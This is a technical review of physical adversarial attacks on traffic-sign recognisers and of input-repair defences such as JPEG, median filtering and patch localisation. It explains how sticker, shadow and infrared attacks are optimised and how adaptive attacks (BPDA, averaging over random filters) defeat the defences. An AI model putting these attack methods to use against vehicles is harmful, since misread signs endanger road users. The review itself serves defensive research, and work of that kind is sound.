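# Repairing the camera image to defend traffic-sign recognition against physical attacks, without retraining or new hardware

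## How a car reads a sign, how attackers alter it, and where a defence can act

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a driving system that finds and identifies road signs in camera images. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of TSR in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. In many cars, TSR only shows the driver a speed limit or a stop sign on the dashboard, but cars with more automation can act on the result themselves.

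A neural network names the sign, and carefully chosen changes to the image can make it give a wrong answer while a person still reads the sign easily. In a physical attack, someone makes the change in the real world, on or near the sign. Stickers, projected light, shadows and infrared lamps have all worked in published tests. A carmaker could respond by retraining the network on attacked images or by changing the camera. Input-side repair instead uses a program to clean, mask or rebuild the image before the network reads it, so neither the network nor the camera has to change.

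### From the lens to the driving decision

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records about 20 frames a second, and the sign fills a small group of pixels that grows from frame to frame. In a two-stage system, a detector finds the sign and draws a box around it. Software cuts out the box (the sign crop), resizes it and passes it to the recogniser, the trained model that names the sign. A one-stage system, such as one built on the YOLO family of detectors, uses a single network that divides the frame into regions and outputs positions and names together. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes both designs, and rates one-stage systems as needing less computation and two-stage systems as more accurate.

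The term "two-stage" is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use it for detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then labels them inside one network, without outputting a separate image of the sign. A repair program that expects a cropped image of the sign can run between a detector and a separate recogniser. If one network does both jobs, the program must either process the whole frame or find the sign itself first.

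A car rarely relies on a single frame. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) assumed that a car would classify only every tenth frame or so and take a majority vote. The system then has to decide what to show and when. In the cars that Wang and colleagues drove, a new speed limit appeared on the display only when the car was about halfway past the sign. This makes sense because the limit starts there, but a stop sign has to appear earlier.

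Much of the research tests only the recogniser, on ready-cut crops from two datasets, so the results leave out the detector, the vote and the display logic. GTSRB holds German signs in 43 classes. LISA holds American signs in 47 classes, but so unevenly that researchers keep only the most common, usually 16 or 17. Eykholt and colleagues trained a small network on each dataset, and later attack papers reused both networks. LISA-CNN classified 91% of unattacked test signs correctly, and GTSRB-CNN 95.7%. The team had no German stop sign to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB-CNN's data with American ones.

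### What each attack does to the pixels

A sticker covers part of the sign. If x is the clean image, M a mask with ones where the sticker sits and zeros elsewhere, and p the printed pattern, the camera image is roughly x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p. An alteration like this, confined to one region in which the attacker controls every pixel, is called a patch. The image no longer contains the part of the sign under the patch, so a repair program can only infer it from the rest of the sign, other frames or knowledge of what signs look like.

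A shadow removes less information from the image because it dims the sign's markings without covering them. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured 400 photographs and found that lightness inside a shadow averaged 0.43 of lightness outside it, while the two colour channels barely changed (0.99 and 0.90). Their simulated attack therefore multiplies the lightness of the pixels inside a triangle by 0.43 and leaves their colour unchanged. The team excluded images that were already dark, and the attack made LISA-CNN misread 98.23% of the remaining test signs and GTSRB-CNN 90.47%. With a fainter shadow, at 0.70 of normal lightness, the rates were 72.71% and 66.73%. In principle, a program that knew the shadow's outline and the darkening factor could restore the original lightness by dividing by that factor.

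Projectors and lasers add light to the light the sign already reflects, so pixels in the lit region get brighter or change hue. The original pattern remains in the image until the sensor saturates, which erases it as completely as a sticker would.

Infrared attacks also add light, but in a band that people cannot see. Human vision stops at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while typical silicon camera sensors respond up to about 1,000 and record near-infrared light as red, purple or magenta (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026, *The Spectrum Strikes Back*). The attack in that paper mounts a spinning bar of infrared LEDs in front of the sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that shines an infrared flashlight through a patterned film and costs less than US$50. These attacks work only if the camera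 has no infrared-blocking filter.

### The attack as an optimisation

Attackers seldom guess where a sticker should go. They compute it. The method that most later work builds on is Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues. It searches for the alteration δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[ J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y\* ) ]

f is the recogniser, y\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and J is the loss, which is small when f gives that answer. E averages over many views xᵢ of the same sign: real photographs from different distances and angles, plus synthetic changes of brightness and cropping. Tᵢ rotates and scales the sticker to match each view. Without this average, the attack might work from one camera position and fail a metre further on. The mask M keeps the alteration on the sign, in a shape that looks like graffiti. The first term penalises large alterations,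 and λ sets how strongly. For each sticker colour, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies the distances to all the colours a printer can produce, so it is zero when every sticker colour is printable.

The team ran the search twice to place the mask. The first run covered the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, and showed where the recogniser was most sensitive. The second run put the stickers in those areas.

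Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made LISA-CNN classify it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. Sticker attacks on GTSRB-CNN succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from a moving car. LISA-CNN was often close to the right answer. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30, a gap that even a crude repair might close. GTSRB-CNN, by contrast, gave the wrong answer a confidence above 0.9 at more than half of the positions.

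The researchers had also cropped every image by hand. When they varied the crop at random, the share of images classified as the attacker's chosen sign fell to about 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but the networks still misclassified 90% and 100% of the images, respectively.

RP2 is a white-box attack, which means it uses the recogniser's weights to work out which way to change each pixel. An attacker without the weights can query the recogniser and watch its confidence scores, as Zhong and colleagues did. Their search moved the three corners of the shadow until the recogniser's answer changed, which took 91 queries on average for LISA-CNN and 127 for GTSRB-CNN. The alternative is a transfer attack, which the attacker computes against a surrogate model they do have and then tries on the real target. For a car on the road, transfer is the more realistic case, because manufacturers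 do not publish their models.

Adding a repair program R means that the system computes f(R(x′)) instead of f(x′). An attack computed against f alone may fail simply because R disturbs a pattern that was tuned for f. An adaptive attack includes R in the optimisation to find a pattern that survives the repair. Preventing gradients from flowing through R does not guarantee protection, because an attacker can search by querying the system, which requires no gradients. Results against attacks computed for f alone are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about R.

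### Four places to defend, and three meanings of "no retraining"

Defenders can act on the sign, the camera, the image or the recogniser. They can put up barriers at the sign to block projected light, or fit it with a radio unit that broadcasts its meaning. They can also add optical filters to the camera or retrain the recogniser on attacked examples. Cao and colleagues review these options and choose to act on the image. Their main reason is that commercial traffic-sign recognition systems are closed products whose models outsiders cannot retrain and whose hardware is expensive to redesign.

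That argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who cannot retrain a closed system usually cannot insert a program between its camera and its recogniser either. The more likely user of input-side repair is the manufacturer or its supplier, who has a tested recogniser and would rather not change it.

"No retraining" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means only that the recogniser's weights stay fixed, or frozen, which is true of every input-side repair by definition. SafeSign, built by Cao and colleagues, meets this definition but still trains two other networks, one to generate damaged signs and one to restore them. This raises the usual concern that future attacks may not resemble the training examples.

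A stronger claim is that the repair module itself needs no training, which is true of JPEG compression and median blur. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried such filters against their own attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* because a carmaker could add them cheaply.

The remaining claim, about access to the recogniser, depends on how developers train the repair network. They can check whether the frozen recogniser classifies the repaired sign correctly and send the error back through it to the repair network. This leaves the recogniser's weights unchanged but uses its gradients, so the developers need its internals or a good copy of them. If they instead train the network only to make damaged crops look like clean ones, they need nothing from the recogniser, and can at least try putting the network in front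 of another supplier's model. The access claim is independent of the training claim, because a repair network may need a great deal of training but no gradients from the recogniser.

### How large the threat is

Sticker attacks with success rates near 100% made headlines. Two larger studies give a more sober picture, and they do so by different routes.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the *REAP* benchmark from 8,433 real street photographs containing 14,651 signs. They worked out each sign's perspective and lighting so that software can draw any digital patch onto the sign as it would appear in a photograph. They checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. They then attacked three sign detectors with full access to the weights, but used only one patch per class of sign, computed from five images and applied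 to every sign of that class. They counted a sign as missed if the detector failed to find it or misclassified it.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% missed | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

A small patch lowers an undefended detector's performance by 11 to 18 percentage points. The largest patch, close in size to those in the well-known stop-sign demonstrations, defeats the detectors on at least half of the signs, but it is easy to notice.

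Hingun and colleagues also show why earlier figures were higher. On a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 classes, the small patch succeeded against 39.2% of the signs that Faster R-CNN had detected. When they instead pasted patches onto clean synthetic signs, as many earlier papers had done, the figure was 73.1%. Lighting explains a good part of the gap. A printed patch dims along with the scene, and when they removed that effect, attack success rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. Defences tested on clean crops with full-brightness patches therefore probably face stronger attacks than they would on the street.

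Retraining did well on the same benchmark, so its results are a target for image repair. After adversarial training (training on attacked images), Faster R-CNN missed 3.8% of signs with the small patch and 13.9% with the largest. YOLOF improved less and still missed 57.7% with the largest patch. The one-patch-per-class rule makes all of these results look somewhat better than they would against a less restricted attacker. On the 11-class version, the attack success rate against the retrained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0% when the attacker could compute a separate patch for each sign.

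REAP tests attacks only against the detector, whereas Wang and colleagues tested printed attacks on actual cars in a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported success against one commercial system. Wang and colleagues covered four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and focused on hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from noticing a real sign. They used three published methods to design stickers against two public detectors, put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park, and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each setup.

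The attacks failed every time in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and surrogate model, and worked every time in the other two. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition on the same car, and the same methods failed against its speed-limit recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The published transfer rates also did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. A version of RP2 adapted to detectors had the lowest published rate of the three methods, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes, while the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, produced none. The team estimates that its sample represents at least a third of TSR-equipped cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car from five brands, with at most one model tested from each.

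Some of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, which may be part of the explanation. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

Memorisation changes an attack's chance of success. Suppose the approach to the sign is divided into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, so its chance is f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ. An appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that does not exist, has to succeed in only one, so its chance is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ). With five stretches and a 50% rate in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%. When Wang and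 colleagues applied the hiding formula to their own outdoor measurements with white-box stickers, RP2's hiding rate dropped from 56.8% to 6.6%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the stretches are independent, but views of one sticker in one afternoon's light surely are not, so the true hiding rates are likely to be higher. Memory also cannot be the only protection, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, while the car that was fooled by two of the attacks has it. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these systems, so what else protected them remains unknown.

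The prediction about appearing attacks has held up better. Ma and colleagues designed roadside images that people do not take for signs and tested them on two commercial cars, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a false sign in 97% of passes. The poor results of stickers meant to hide signs therefore do not show that commercial recognisers are hard to fool in general.

Memory changes the defender's task in the same way. Against a hiding attack, a repair program has to succeed in only one stretch of the approach, because the car remembers the sign from then on, but against an appearing attack it must succeed in every stretch. Most tests of image repair instead cover attacks that make one sign read as another. The outcome of these attacks depends on whether a later reading overwrites an earlier one. If it does not, the car keeps the reading it made from farthest away,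 where the sign is smallest and the repair program has the fewest pixels to work with. If it does, the car keeps the nearest reading of a speed limit, but for a stop sign the driver may see the display alternate between the right and the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues describe these cases but did not test them on the cars.

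## Fixed filters applied to every image

The simplest input-side repair is a fixed filter, which applies the same calculation to every image, whether or not anyone has tampered with the sign. Standard image software already includes most of these filters. Researchers first tested them against faint noise spread over a whole digital image, and success there is a poor guide to how well they work against stickers and shadows.

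### What each filter does to a block of pixels

A block of white paint on a sign might have a brightness of 200 at every pixel, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker could add a faint checkerboard that changes half of the pixels to 203 and the other half to 197. They could cast a shadow that dims the block to 86, using the average factor of 0.43 that Zhong and colleagues measured. Or they could cover the block with black tape that has a brightness of 20.

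JPEG compression splits the image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels. It rewrites each square as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to the finest checkerboard, with a coefficient for the strength of each. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people hardly notice them. Most of the attacker's checkerboard ends up in the finest pattern, with a coefficient of about 20. At quality 75 (out of 100), the usual step for that pattern is 50, so the result rounds to zero and the decoded square is a flat 200 again. The shadow and the tape change the flat tone, where the steps are small, so they keep their values of 86 and 20 after decoding.

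Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel down to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, 32 apart, so 197 and 203 both become 192 and the checkerboard disappears. The shadow becomes 64 and the tape 0, both still far from 192. Rounding can also amplify noise. If the paint had a brightness of 192, noise of 1 in either direction would give 191 and 193, which round down to 160 and 192, so a difference of 2 grows to 32.

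A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, usually 3 × 3 pixels. If one pixel is 240 and its eight neighbours are close to 200, the middle value is about 200, so the filter removes the spike. The checkerboard passes through unchanged because five of the nine pixels in every window share the centre's value. The tape and the shadow also pass through, since they fill whole windows. A digit stroke one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels, so the filter erases it. This is a problem for a car that keeps the reading it made from farthest away, when the strokes are thinnest.

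Histogram equalisation replaces each brightness with the share of pixels at or below it, stretched to the full scale. If the noisy block were the whole image, 197 would become 128 and 203 would become 255, so the filter magnifies faint noise. It is more promising against changes of lighting. Dimming a whole image evenly doesn't change the order of its pixels from dark to bright, so equalisation gives the same result as before. A shadow across half of the sign can change the order, because white paint in the shade may be darker than red paint in the sun. Equalising small tiles separately would work better, at least in tiles wholly in shadow.

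Random resize-and-pad changes the image's size by a random amount and places it at a random position in a black frame. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) enlarged images of 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 and padded them to 331. Stretching a row of four noisy pixels (203, 197, 203, 197) to five by interpolation gives 203, 198.5, 200, 201.5 and 197, which is no longer the attacker's pattern. The same stretch turns four pixels of black tape into five black pixels, so the tape stays in the image.

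### Why faint noise is the easy case

An attacker who wants invisible noise looks for the smallest change that alters the recogniser's answer. The altered image therefore lies just past the point where the answer switches, and a slight disturbance can push it back. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that a 2 × 2 median filter works so well against what were then the most effective attacks because they change the image so little. Noise that an attacker computes in many small steps also depends on exact pixel positions. Xie and colleagues found that it often failed when they shifted the padding by a single pixel.

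In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested filters on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, against an attacker who knew the network but not the filter. They used JPEG compression at quality 75, 3-bit colour and a cropping method that averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops. Without a filter, nearly all attacks succeeded. With the random crops, the network correctly classified 40–60% of attacked images, compared with 76% of unattacked ones.

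Stickers have neither weakness, since they can be visible and must be coarse to work from several metres away. Those of Eykholt and colleagues often pushed GTSRB-CNN far past the switching point. Studies outside traffic-sign recognition show that coarse patterns can survive JPEG compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a protective pattern for personal photographs, placed mostly in low and middle frequencies, whose structure survives compression at quality 75 and 50. *Checkerboard* (2026) studies hidden triggers planted during training. Strong compression suppressed a pixel-sized pattern, but a coarser version still worked under milder compression.

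JPEG compression can stop patches that rely on fine texture if it is strong enough. *DRIFT* (2026) tested it against patches that make simulated robots fail at their tasks. At quality 75 and above, the patches still worked 75–100% of the time on two of the four groups of tasks, but at quality 50 their success rate dropped to about 2%. JPEG left the patch in the image but damaged the texture that made it effective. Black and white rectangles like those used in RP2 have little fine texture, so JPEG would probably weaken them less.

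Filters can also help detect attacks. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the network on the original image and a filtered copy, and treated a large difference between the two outputs as a sign of an attack. When attacks were computed without knowledge of the filters, this method detected 98% of them on handwritten digits and 85% on ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of normal images. At 20 frames a second, that would be about one false alarm every second, so a car would need to combine results from many frames before acting on an alarm. Xu and colleagues also warned that they could not guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to the filters.

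### Nine defences on German and American signs

The broadest test of these filters on traffic signs comes from Clemson University and was partly funded by BMW. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) compared nine existing defences with their own training method, LAMDA, in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained four recognisers on each of two datasets, GTSRB and a 16-class version of LISA. The recognisers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16.

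They attacked the signs with simulated shadows, simulated natural light such as glare and reflections, and RP2 stickers. They computed every attack against the small GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN networks and then tested all the recognisers on the same altered images, so these are all transfer attacks.

Three of the nine defences change the training. Label smoothing makes the training targets less absolute, Gaussian augmentation adds blur and noise to the training images, and dropout switches off parts of the network at random. Five others are the filters described above. The ninth, randomised smoothing, averages the recogniser's answers over several noisy copies of the image. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on GTSRB. The top row gives accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

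| Defence | Clean | Light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| JPEG | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| Bit-depth reduction | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
| Median filter | −4.8 | −7.5 | −12.8 | −5.8 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.05 |
| Random resize-and-pad | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |
| Randomised smoothing | −3.7 | −6.8 | −11.7 | +0.4 |
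| Label smoothing | +0.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| Gaussian augmentation | −3.2 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −6.1 |
| Dropout | −2.2 | −1.1 | −8.3 | −7.3 |
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |

JPEG compression gains 8.74 points against stickers but loses 11.79 against shadows. Its rounding may explain the loss. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 50 preserves a detail of the sign that has a coefficient of 50 in sunlight, but a shadow that dims the sign to 0.43 of its brightness reduces that coefficient to 21.5, which rounds to zero. The filter therefore removes more of the sign's markings where a shadow has already weakened them.

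The gain against stickers does not carry over to other recognisers. JPEG helped against RP2 in only three of the eight combinations of recogniser and dataset, and it lowered Swin-T's score on GTSRB by 8.96 points. Bit-depth reduction helped in four combinations and hurt in the other four, with changes ranging from +9.03 points for ViT-B/16 on GTSRB to −6.03 points for the same network on LISA. A supplier could not predict from these results how a filter would affect its own recogniser.

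The median filter helped against shadows in one of the eight combinations, and random resizing helped in none. Neither helped against light in any combination. Histogram equalisation did best, gaining 0.5 to 4.5 points against shadows in six combinations, as its effect on lighting would suggest. Its figures for the two ResNets on GTSRB are hard to trust, though, because all except those for RP2 are changes of 0.001 points, less than the 0.008 points that a single image is worth in the official GTSRB test set of 12,630.

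Random resizing lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by about 22 points for both ResNets but only 3 to 4 points for the transformers, and on LISA by at most 2 points. MohajerAnsari and colleagues write that they tried several settings for each defence and report the best. That is hard to reconcile with the 71.8 points of clean accuracy that ResNet-18 lost on LISA under randomised smoothing, because a weak enough setting of either method would have changed almost nothing. Since the team was comparing these two defences with its own method, other researchers should repeat the tuning before anyone dismisses them.

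The setting also matters for JPEG. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that an extra round of JPEG at quality 50 lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by 6.38 to 9.11 percentage points for recognisers with planted triggers. One recogniser's clean accuracy fell from 99.13% without the extra round to 98.97% at quality 90, 92.84% at 75 and 90.02% at 50. Compression strong enough to damage a textured patch is therefore likely to damage some signs too.

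### The training method in the same study

LAMDA is an alternative to input-side repair that changes the recogniser's training and leaves the image unchanged. It uses descriptions of signs in ordinary language as an extra training signal. A vision-language model, NVILA, first describes each class of sign in a sentence, for example as a red octagon that means a mandatory stop. A text encoder, OpenCLIP, then turns the descriptions and class names into vectors, which stay fixed from then on.

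During training, a small adapter network maps the recogniser's image features into the same space as the text vectors. The training minimises

L = L_CE + λ·L_align + μ·L_proto

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. L_align is small when the image features lie close to the description of the correct sign and far from the descriptions of other signs. L_proto uses the similarity between class names as softer targets, so confusing two similarly named signs is penalised less than confusing two unrelated ones. The team set both weights, λ and μ, to 1. After training, they discard the adapter and the text vectors, so the finished recogniser runs as fast as before.

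LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, recogniser and dataset, by up to 12.5 points against shadows on GTSRB and 13.2 against light on LISA. With ResNet-18 on GTSRB, L_align alone added 2.99 points against shadows, L_proto alone added 4.85, and both together added 12.5. Replacing the descriptions and names with irrelevant text lowered accuracy against shadows by 6.41 points, so the content of the text matters, not just the extra loss terms.

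Clean accuracy fell only for ResNet-18 on LISA, by 0.23 points. On GTSRB, adding the gains to the baselines gives 99.99% for all four recognisers. This result should be checked independently because four different networks reached the same near-perfect score.

The team also attached two printed paper bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a real Speed Limit 35 sign and photographed it from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 metres. The four ordinary recognisers named the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions in 12 of 16. Each set of 16 cases comes from four networks classifying the same four photographs of one sign, so it provides much less evidence than 16 independent trials would. A car at 50 km/h covers 4.58 metres in a third of a second. The team did not try the filters on these photographs.

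MohajerAnsari and colleagues left out adversarial training because they limited every method to clean training data, and they left attacks computed against the deployed recogniser to future work. The undefended ResNet-18 still classified half of the RP2 signs correctly, so the attacks were fairly weak, yet the filters did more harm than good in most combinations.

### Filters as one layer among several

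A single weak filter might still be useful as part of a larger system. In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) built such a system around two synchronised cameras, a wide-view one for medium distances and a narrow-view one for long distances. They tested it on 100 driving sequences, mostly with disturbances such as rain, glare, dirt and objects blocking the sign. Their "attack success rate" counts every sign or traffic light that the detector missed or misnamed under these conditions.

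The filter layer reduces colours to 5 bits and applies a 3 × 3 median filter. The 2026 journal version reports that 3 or 4 bits lowered accuracy on clean images and that median windows larger than 5 × 5 blurred the text on signs. Another layer divides the network's scores by 3 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the output less confident. The 2025 preprint wrongly calls this layer "defensive distillation", which is a training method, and the journal version corrects the error. The system then uses the less uncertain of the two cameras' answers and takes a weighted vote over five to seven frames.

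The whole system cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. The 2025 version adds one layer at a time. The filters lower the rate to 34.2%, only a sixth of the total improvement. Softening the scores then lowers it to 30.8%, choosing between the cameras and cross-checking them to 23.6%, and voting to 18.2%. The figure for softening is doubtful because dividing every score by 3 cannot change which one is highest, and the 2026 version gives the same 30.8% for softening alone, without the filters.

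Most of the benefit therefore comes from parts that a filter-only defence lacks. The second camera adds about $500 per car. Voting delays the answer by 167 to 233 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels up to 6.5 metres. The physical evidence is also limited. The team recreated 15 scenarios with printed signs, but they all involved rain, glare, dirt or blocked views, and none used an optimised sticker.

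### Computing an attack through a filter

The main obstacle to an adaptive attack on a filter is getting a useful gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the recogniser's answer. With 3-bit rounding, raising a pixel from 200 to 201 changes nothing, because both values become 192. The gradient through the filter is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to choose how to change the pixels. Guo and colleagues counted this as a strength of such defences.

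Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around it that they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In the forward pass, the attacker runs the real filter R and then the recogniser f. In the backward pass, they replace the filter with a smooth approximation. A filter changes most images only slightly, so the simplest approximation is to pretend that it does nothing:

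∇ₓ f(R(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at R(x)

In the example, the attacker computes the recogniser's gradient at 192 and finds, say, that a brighter pixel would help. They raise the original pixel a little at each step, as if the filter were not there. The filtered value stays at 192 until the original pixel reaches 224, then jumps to 224, and the recogniser receives a brighter pixel. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The attacker has to keep the real filter in the forward pass, because using the approximation in both directions works far less well.

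A random filter needs a different remedy, because a gradient for one random size and position is of little use for the next. The attacker averages over many random draws t instead:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Xie and colleagues tested random resize-and-pad against an attack averaged over a small fixed set of patterns, and the network still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They considered averaging over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns during the attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They also made the network give their chosen answer for every image when it used the filters proposed by Guo and colleagues, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction. The same technique also applies to programs that paint over patches or regenerate the image.

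The attack's success depends partly on how well the attacker approximates the filter. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports results for a classifier that receives JPEG-compressed images and classifies 70.3% of unattacked images correctly. In the mildest of three attack settings, accuracy was 65.7% against an attacker without access to the system's internals. It fell to 18.7% when the attacker ignored JPEG in the backward pass, and to 5.2% when they approximated it with a neural network.

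These attackers could alter every pixel. An attack limited to a patch regained only part of its success. In *DRIFT*, including JPEG at quality 50 in the attack's computation raised its success rate from 2% to 28.7%, still well below the rate without a defence. Joshi and colleagues report a similar pattern for their full system, where a digital attack succeeded 26.4% of the time when it took the defence into account and 18.2% when it did not.

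### What physical constraints take away from the attacker

Athalye and colleagues computed separate noise for each image, in up to 10,000 steps. But on the road, a single sticker has to work in every frame, use printable colours and stay within the sign. The sticker's finest details are lost before any filter runs. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide spans 32 pixels, each pixel covers more than 2 centimetres, so anything smaller blends into its surroundings. The box around the sign also shifts from frame to frame, which moves JPEG's grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks across the sticker. The attacker also probably doesn't know which filter the car uses, or at what setting.

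These limits help the defender less than one might expect. Fine, position-dependent noise is what the filters remove best, and a physical attacker could not have used it anyway. RP2 already averages over distances, angles and lighting, so a filter adds just one more operation inside the average:

E[ J( f( R( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ) ), y\* ) ]

An attacker who does not know which filter is used can average over several likely ones. Zhong and colleagues' shadow search uses only queries, so it does not need the approximation in the backward pass. It would work just as well with a filter in place if the attacker can query the filter and the recogniser together.

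None of these studies measured how much harder a filter makes a real sticker attack. The attacks that took the defence into account were all digital or simulated, and the printed bars in the Clemson test were computed without a filter.

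## Finding the altered region and painting over it

A fixed filter treats every pixel alike, so a setting strong enough to damage a patch also damages the sign around it. A more selective program works in two steps. It first finds the patch and marks its pixels in a mask M̂, which is an estimate of the true mask M. This step is called localisation. It then replaces only the marked pixels with some filling c:

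x̂ = (1 − M̂)·x′ + M̂·c

If M̂ misses part of the patch, that part stays in the image and may still fool the recogniser. M̂ can also include unaltered parts of the sign, in which case the program erases genuine information.

### Searching for unusual texture

When attackers put no limits on how a patch looks, the optimisation usually produces something like coloured static, with large jumps between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a search for such jumps. Their method (LGS) measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel, in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b:

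‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

It rescales these values so that the largest in the image is 1 and the smallest 0, and calls the result g. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, keeps g in blocks where it averages more than 0.1, and sets it to zero elsewhere. The repaired image is

T(x) = x·(1 − λ·g)

with λ = 2.3 and the product λ·g capped at 1. Despite its name, the method mostly darkens. A marked pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with g above 0.43 turns black.

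On ImageNet, patches covering 2% of the picture cut a network's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. LGS raised it to 70.9%, compared with 45.0% for JPEG compression at quality 30. Accuracy on unpatched pictures with LGS was 71.1%. However, Naseer and colleagues placed the patches near the border of the picture, where they rarely touch the main object, whereas a sticker on a sign always covers part of the sign.

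Jedi (2023) searches for high entropy instead, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

H = −Σ pₖ·log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels in the window with brightness k. A plain white window has an entropy of 0 bits, a window that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one with 64 equally common brightness levels has 6 bits. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a later patch detector, describes Jedi's steps. Jedi maps the local entropy and marks the areas above a threshold derived from clean images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, then cleans up this mask, and Jedi inpaints the marked area. When used as an alarm, Jedi runs the recogniser on the image before and after the repair and reports an attack if the results differ.

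A patch does not have to look like static, though. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) took an attack that hides people from a detector and made its patches smooth by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. They measured the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds and names objects. With LGS, the detector scored 73.3 against ordinary patches and 58.5 against smooth ones. Without a defence, it scored below 2 against either.

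The black and white stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues should be even harder to find this way. Their gradient is close to zero except along the outline, and a window over the outline has an entropy of only about 1 bit.

### Why ordinary signs cause false alarms

Signs have bold markings and hard edges so that drivers can read them at a glance, and LGS targets those same features. A block of 15 × 15 pixels might contain one black digit stroke running from top to bottom on white paint. If the stroke's left and right edges each give one column of pixels the maximum g of 1, the block's average is 30/225, or about 0.13, which is above the threshold of 0.1. LGS therefore marks the block and blackens the outline of the stroke, even on an unaltered sign.

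Entropy works better on a clean stroke, because two colours give about 1 bit however strongly they contrast. Dirt, foliage behind the sign or several colours in one window would raise the entropy.

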